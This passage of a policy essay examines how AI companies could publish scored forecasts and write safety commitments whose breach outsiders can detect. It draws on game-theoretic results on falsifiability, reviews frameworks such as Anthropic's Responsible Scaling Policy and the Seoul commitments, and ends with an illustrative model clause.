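| Event | An OpenAI system takes a one-page research question through to a written result, with no human help in between |
| Size | It succeeds at 20 or more of 40 projects that each took a skilled researcher about a month, and costs no more than the researcher did |
| Deadline | The system is in use at OpenAI by the end of 31 March 2028 (UTC), and testing ends by 30 June |
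| Source | An outside evaluator picks projects that researchers elsewhere have finished but not published, and three independent experts grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them |
| Probability | OpenAI states it now and updates it every six months |
| No access | If OpenAI doesn't let the evaluator test the system, the goal counts as missed |

OpenAI might object that a month is too long, or that its researcher will be allowed to ask for help. Either objection would be useful, because OpenAI would then have to say what it does mean. The probability matters because March 2028 is a goal, and companies often set goals that they expect to miss. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks it has a 30% or a 90% chance of meeting this one.

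OpenAI agrees with part of this approach, writing that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. A duty to forecast would require companies to publish what they expect next as well as what has already happened. For example, a company would state the success rate it expects its agents to reach in six months on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

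### When a falsifiable forecast is worthless

A public body might require only that each adviser's forecast rule out at least one outcome. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, proved that this requirement can't distinguish an informed adviser from an uninformed one who forecasts strategically.

In Olszewski and Sandroni's model, a tester pays an expert for a theory and fines the expert if events contradict it. The tester has no idea what is likely. The draft version, *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), illustrates the problem with balls of different colours in an urn. The same calculation applies to the year in which a company will reach the next risk tier. Suppose there are ten possible answers: each year from 2027 to 2035, and "later or never". The adviser earns $1,000 for declaring one answer impossible and pays a $9,000 fine if that answer proves right.

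- An informed adviser rules out the least likely answer. With ten answers, its chance is at most 10%, so the expected fine is at most $900 and she gains at least $100 on average.
- An ignorant adviser who simply picks 2031 could be unlucky and lose $8,000. If she judges every offer by its worst case, she refuses.
- An ignorant adviser who picks an answer with a ten-sided die has a 10% chance of paying the fine *whatever the right answer is*. She expects to gain $100 even in the worst case, so she accepts.

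In general, with n answers, a fee u and a fine d, both kinds of adviser accept if u ≥ d/n. A fine above $10,000 would deter both the ignorant adviser and an informed one with good evidence that all ten answers were equally likely. Making advisers rule out three answers instead of one doesn't help, because it raises the risk for both in the same way. The rule also forces an honest adviser who thinks every answer is possible to say that one is impossible.

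More data doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a monthly record of whether any AI company reports a serious incident. The ignorant adviser tosses a coin ten times to produce a pattern of yeses and noes, and predicts that the first ten months won't follow it. She does the same with eleven tosses for the next eleven months, then twelve, and so on. Her theory rules out something in every period. But the chance that the record matches her pattern and proves her wrong is 1/1,024 in the first period, 1/2,048 in the second, and less than 1/512 across all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant expert can make this chance as small as she likes, so no fine for being wrong is large enough to deter her.

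Rewarding success doesn't work either. If the tester pays a bonus when events fit the theory and never fines the expert afterwards, an ignorant expert can again choose theories at random and do nearly as well as an informed one. In the model, if research costs anything, an expert who judges options by their worst case prefers not to do it.

### Payment rules that do better

Olszewski and Sandroni also found a rule that works. Applied to the next risk tier, it has three steps:

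1. The adviser gives probabilities for every future year. Suppose she puts the chance of reaching the tier at 20% in each year until it happens.
2. The tester finds a waiting time so long that, by her own theory, there is at most a 5% chance of the event coming after it. Here that is 14 years, since 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%.
3. She receives $10,000 now and pays $100,000 if the event comes after 14 or more years without it.

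If her theory is right, her expected fine is about $4,400, so she accepts. An ignorant adviser can choose a theory at random, but every theory leads to some waiting time, and however she chooses, there is a wait with at least a 90% chance of being longer than the one she ends up with. If the event came after that wait, she would expect to lose at least $80,000, so no random choice protects her in the worst case.

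A claim that a huge event will happen after a delay allows for nothing to happen for a very long time before the event arrives. The rule fines people for that outcome. To accept the contract, a believer has to say by when the event should happen.

The contract isn't practical, though. Nobody can wait decades for a result, and Olszewski and Sandroni concede that the ignorant adviser fails only if events take this one course. An adviser who isn't worried about a late arrival would take the $10,000.

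A public body can do better by dropping the demand that every informed adviser should profit. It could subtract the adviser's Brier score from the baseline's and pay her $100,000 times the difference. Suppose the baseline is 30%. An adviser with good reason to believe the probability is 70% expects to earn 0.4² × $100,000, or $16,000. An adviser who knows nothing can copy the baseline and earn nothing. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between 10% and 50%, she loses $4,000 on average whether or not the event happens, although random guessing protected her under the falsifiability rule. An expert whose careful research confirms the baseline also earns nothing, so the body would have to pay for research separately.

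*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, also by Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), shows that ignorant experts can pass many tests that rarely reject correct forecasts. To prevent this, such a test must use what experts say they would predict after seeing data that isn't yet available. A panel should therefore ask its advisers what they predict now and what they would predict after different events. *Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can escape rejection if they are free to stay sceptical whatever the evidence, but not if they must accept that well-supported claims are probably true. A panel could therefore agree beforehand how much evidence would oblige a member who always says "too early to tell" to commit to a view.

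Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) partly defend falsifiability, arguing that it can identify worthless theories if informed experts are able to learn more. The example with ten answers suggests why. If further research lets an informed adviser find an answer with only a 1% chance of being correct, she can accept a fine of up to 100 times her fee, while the ignorant adviser still can't risk more than ten times hers. AI companies can plausibly meet this condition because they can run more tests on their own models, but an outside adviser without access to those models is less likely to meet it.

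### Objections to a forecast duty

Companies will worry that their forecasts could be used against them in court. If a company writes that its next model has a 40% chance of passing the tier for biological weapons, and someone then uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will quote that number. The company's own lawyers will therefore recommend a low number or a vague range. The Code already treats information about a company's future plans as subject to change, and states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could add a rule that a forecast alone is not evidence of fault. Full immunity would go too far, because victims have a fair complaint against a company that expected a danger and did nothing.

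Scoring also discourages artificially low probabilities. If a company gives a 5% chance to each of 20 independent events and six happen, either it was extremely unlucky (the odds are about 1 in 3,000) or its forecasts were too low.

Secrecy is a better reason to delay publishing a forecast than to withhold it permanently. A forecast for the next 12 months can reveal a company's plans to its rivals, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from what they publish. A regulator could publish the median of all the companies' forecasts now and each company's forecast after its deadline. Meanwhile, companies could publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a short code computed from the text that would later show whether anyone had altered it. The Code also lets companies draw on estimates they produce with other providers. Joint estimates protect secrets, but if all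 the companies submit the same number, none of them builds its own track record.

Forecasts can also change what happens. A warning may prompt precautions that make it look wrong, and a company that forecasts its own progress can speed up or slow down its work, or postpone the test of its forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks to tighten security. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A single probability for March 2028 would combine OpenAI's view of the technology with its view of whether companies will pause or slow down.

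Companies can separate the two by giving conditional forecasts. Suppose OpenAI put the chance of a long pause at 25%, and its chance of reaching its goal at 60% without one and 20% with one. Its overall forecast would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If a pause came, graders would score the 25% and 20% forecasts and ignore the 60% one. The forecast would also have to define a pause, since work can shift to other models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but extra work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

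Public bodies have the same conflict when they forecast their own decisions. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) showed a 35% chance that the Commission would formally designate a model as having systemic risk by the end of the year. If the Commission had published its own probability, people would have read it as a statement of policy, so outsiders are better placed to forecast such decisions.

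Forecasters who know they are being scored will choose easy questions. Comparing their scores with a baseline removes most of the advantage of doing so, but it doesn't help with the questions a company avoids. If a company answers 18 of 20 core questions and skips the two about biological weapons and loss of control, the regulator should publish those two refusals next to its score.

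## Writing safety commitments whose breach can be seen

AI companies also make promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. A company can miss a forecast through bad luck, but it largely controls whether it keeps a promise. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the company from a broken promise than from a missed forecast, but only if they can recognise the breach.

Many of these promises are conditional commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. The company breaches the commitment only if the model reaches the threshold and the company doesn't act. A company that decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold can therefore always avoid a breach by deciding that it hasn't.

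### The parts of a conditional commitment

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A complete promise has six parts, and a vague word in any of them lets the company release such a model and still claim it kept the promise.

| Part | Vague wording | How the company complies whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "Meaningful uplift" to an attacker | It calls the uplift too small to be meaningful |
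| Test | "Appropriate evaluations" | It picks a test that misses the danger |
| Action | "May consider" a pause | It considers a pause and carries on |
| Time limit | "Promptly" | It calls any delay prompt |
| Verifier | Outside experts "where relevant" | It decides that they aren't relevant |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | It admits the breach and carries on |

Several of these phrases come from real safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found "meaningful uplift" and "may consider" in the documents that companies publish about managing catastrophic risks.

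One vague term can make a commitment hard to check, even if the rest is exact. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model and using it for research on making future models more capable. The length of the wait is exact, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". If Anthropic decides that a model doesn't advance the frontier, no wait is required.

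None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied set a measurable limit on how often jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) may succeed, such as less than 1% of the time. Such a limit would also need a minimum number of test attempts. If jailbreaks succeed 1% of the time, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5%.

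### Two real clauses

Anthropic's current framework has an exact clause about its Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and the safeguards against them, while xAI's August 2025 framework has a loose clause about shutting down a dangerous system.

| Clause | A breach | Not a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | More than six months pass without a new report | The report is thin, mistaken or heavily redacted |
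| xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Nothing | xAI leaves a dangerous system running |

Changing xAI's "may" to "will" wouldn't be enough, because xAI could still call a risk justifiable. Anthropic's clause is easy to check, but it only requires the company to publish a document. Anthropic (2026) published its first Risk Report with the new framework on 24 February, so the next was due by 24 August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August.

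A precise commitment can make even a trivial breach visible. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted, in a note on the policy's web page, that it had finished one round three days late. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Readers could judge both the excuse and the new rule because the old rule had set a specific interval.

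Exact thresholds for dangerous abilities are harder to write. Stelling and colleagues praise one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. It is met when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example), "sustainably for several months". But three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, so a company that relied on this test alone would detect the acceleration too late.

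Some companies measure a model's danger against what competitors offer. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If two companies adopt this rule and finish equally dangerous models in the same month, neither model uniquely enables an attack, so both companies can release theirs without breaking a promise.

### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

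At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong commitment but notes that eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

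The 16 original companies had until 10 February 2025 to keep the promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded them on whether they had kept each part of it. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, none got higher than a B- and six got an F.

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, examined the 12 published frameworks in more detail. They scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave "we will" more credit than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

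The 18% measures how much the companies promised, compared with a demanding ideal, not how many of their promises they kept. No company scored above 50% on commitments to stop development when safeguards fall short. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and those reports are often the only way outsiders can see a breach.

SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Results also depend on what graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because they judged only the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which also looked at what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

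xAI committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. Grok 4 exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published a month after the model's release, left those thresholds out. The draft was not binding, but anyone who read only the final version would have seen no sign of a problem.

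The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies in six areas, including current harms and governance. Anthropic got a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These grades are weaker evidence about the Seoul promises, since DeepSeek never made them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't excuse missing the Seoul deadline.

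The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. People could see this reversal because the companies had stated the bans clearly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known conditional commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise.

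Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.
- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act too.
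- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These are real problems, but none of them prevented Anthropic from keeping its promise. When a result was ambiguous, it had assumed the worst and added the safeguards. If stronger safeguards were impossible, the old policy was to pause. The decisive reason must be the disadvantage of pausing alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the more careful company could leave the less careful ones in the lead.

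The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds the Risk Reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says these goals are not "hard commitments".

Some of the goals are easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had named the comparison beforehand. It could meet another goal with only two measures, because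 that goal was to implement "a number of systematic measures" to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Strictly, Anthropic withdrew the promise before its condition was met. But a promise gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Two weeks before the withdrawal, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it.

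The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Anthropic's executive cited competitors' speed as a reason to drop the promise, and those competitors can now cite Anthropic's speed to justify loosening theirs.

Mowshowitz also reported that, after the change, many people expected Anthropic to do nothing for safety that would interfere much with its business. This prediction can be checked. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"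 when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the prediction was too pessimistic. But Anthropic had published no threshold for these steps, so outsiders can't tell whether it should have acted sooner or when it should stop.

A company that fears pausing alone can promise to pause if others do. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could make this position checkable by naming the companies whose agreement would be enough and saying how soon it would then stop.

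### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, including their rules for models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act includes a similar duty to publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

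Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company can avoid the risk of a fine by writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause". The fines are also small. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, or $1 million every 26 minutes.

A regulator could reduce the first problem by setting minimum wording, or by having companies translate their promises into controls. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes this method, which auditors already use in finance. For example, a promise to protect a model from theft could become a rule that two employees must approve every access to it, which an auditor could check in the access log. Controls are easier to follow than vague requirements, but a company can obey every control and still be unsafe if the controls are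 the wrong ones.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent of SB 53. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would limit self-improving AI and the pace of development. People disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a weak federal law replaced SB 53, companies might no longer have to keep the promises in their frameworks.

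Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can control AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

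No government could clearly breach the Compact as written. It is only a proposal, and the UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. Under the Compact, AI developers would be "quick to report incidents". The wording could be as exact as that of a British cybersecurity bill mentioned in the same announcement, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

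### Flexible wording and open amendments

Companies have a good argument for flexible wording, because a threshold set too early can be wrong. Anthropic once replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy with what it considered a better test, a change that a strict reader could have called a breach. A fixed deadline may also lead a company to rush its tests. And a fixed threshold may be more dangerous than a flexible one if it stops a careful company while its competitors carry on.

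A company can keep its promises exact and still amend them openly when it learns something. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified a threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning, dated the change and published a marked-up copy. Google DeepMind, by contrast, replaced "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" in its framework. Stelling and colleagues list this among changes that companies made without clear justification. Readers can't tell whether Google DeepMind had learned that twofold was the wrong number or no longer wanted to give a number.

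Publishing changes to a safety commitment is not enough if they can take effect immediately. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published an amendment that excluded more kinds of insiders from the potential thieves its stricter security standard had to guard against. The change may have been sensible, but it narrowed the commitment in the same month that Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards. A notice period would prevent this. If the 2023 promise to pause had included one, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise, but only for later models and after critics had had time to respond.

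### A model clause

The clause below concerns biological weapons. Its numbers are illustrative, and experts would have to choose the test. The clause handles ambiguous results by treating a model that passes a quick test as dangerous until slower evidence shows otherwise.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model scores at least as high as the median expert on the 2027 edition of a named test of planning biological experiments. |
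| Test | An outside evaluator runs the test before the company uses the model for anything except testing. If the company uses an untested model, this clause treats the model as having reached the threshold. |
| Action | The company will not release the model, or train another with more computing power, until the evaluator has made 300 varied jailbreak attempts without success or a laboratory trial has found that the model gives novices no significant help. |
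| Time limit | The company stops within 24 hours of receiving the result, whatever its competitors do. |
| Verifier | The regulator chooses the evaluator, who publishes the result within 30 days without needing the company's approval and leaves out only details that would help an attacker. |
| Breach | Using an untested model, failing to stop in time or restarting too early is a breach. The company reports it publicly within 72 hours and pays the regulator 1% of its annual revenue. |
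| Amendment | The company may change this clause by publishing the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. A change that weakens the clause takes effect after 180 days and does not apply to any model already in training. |
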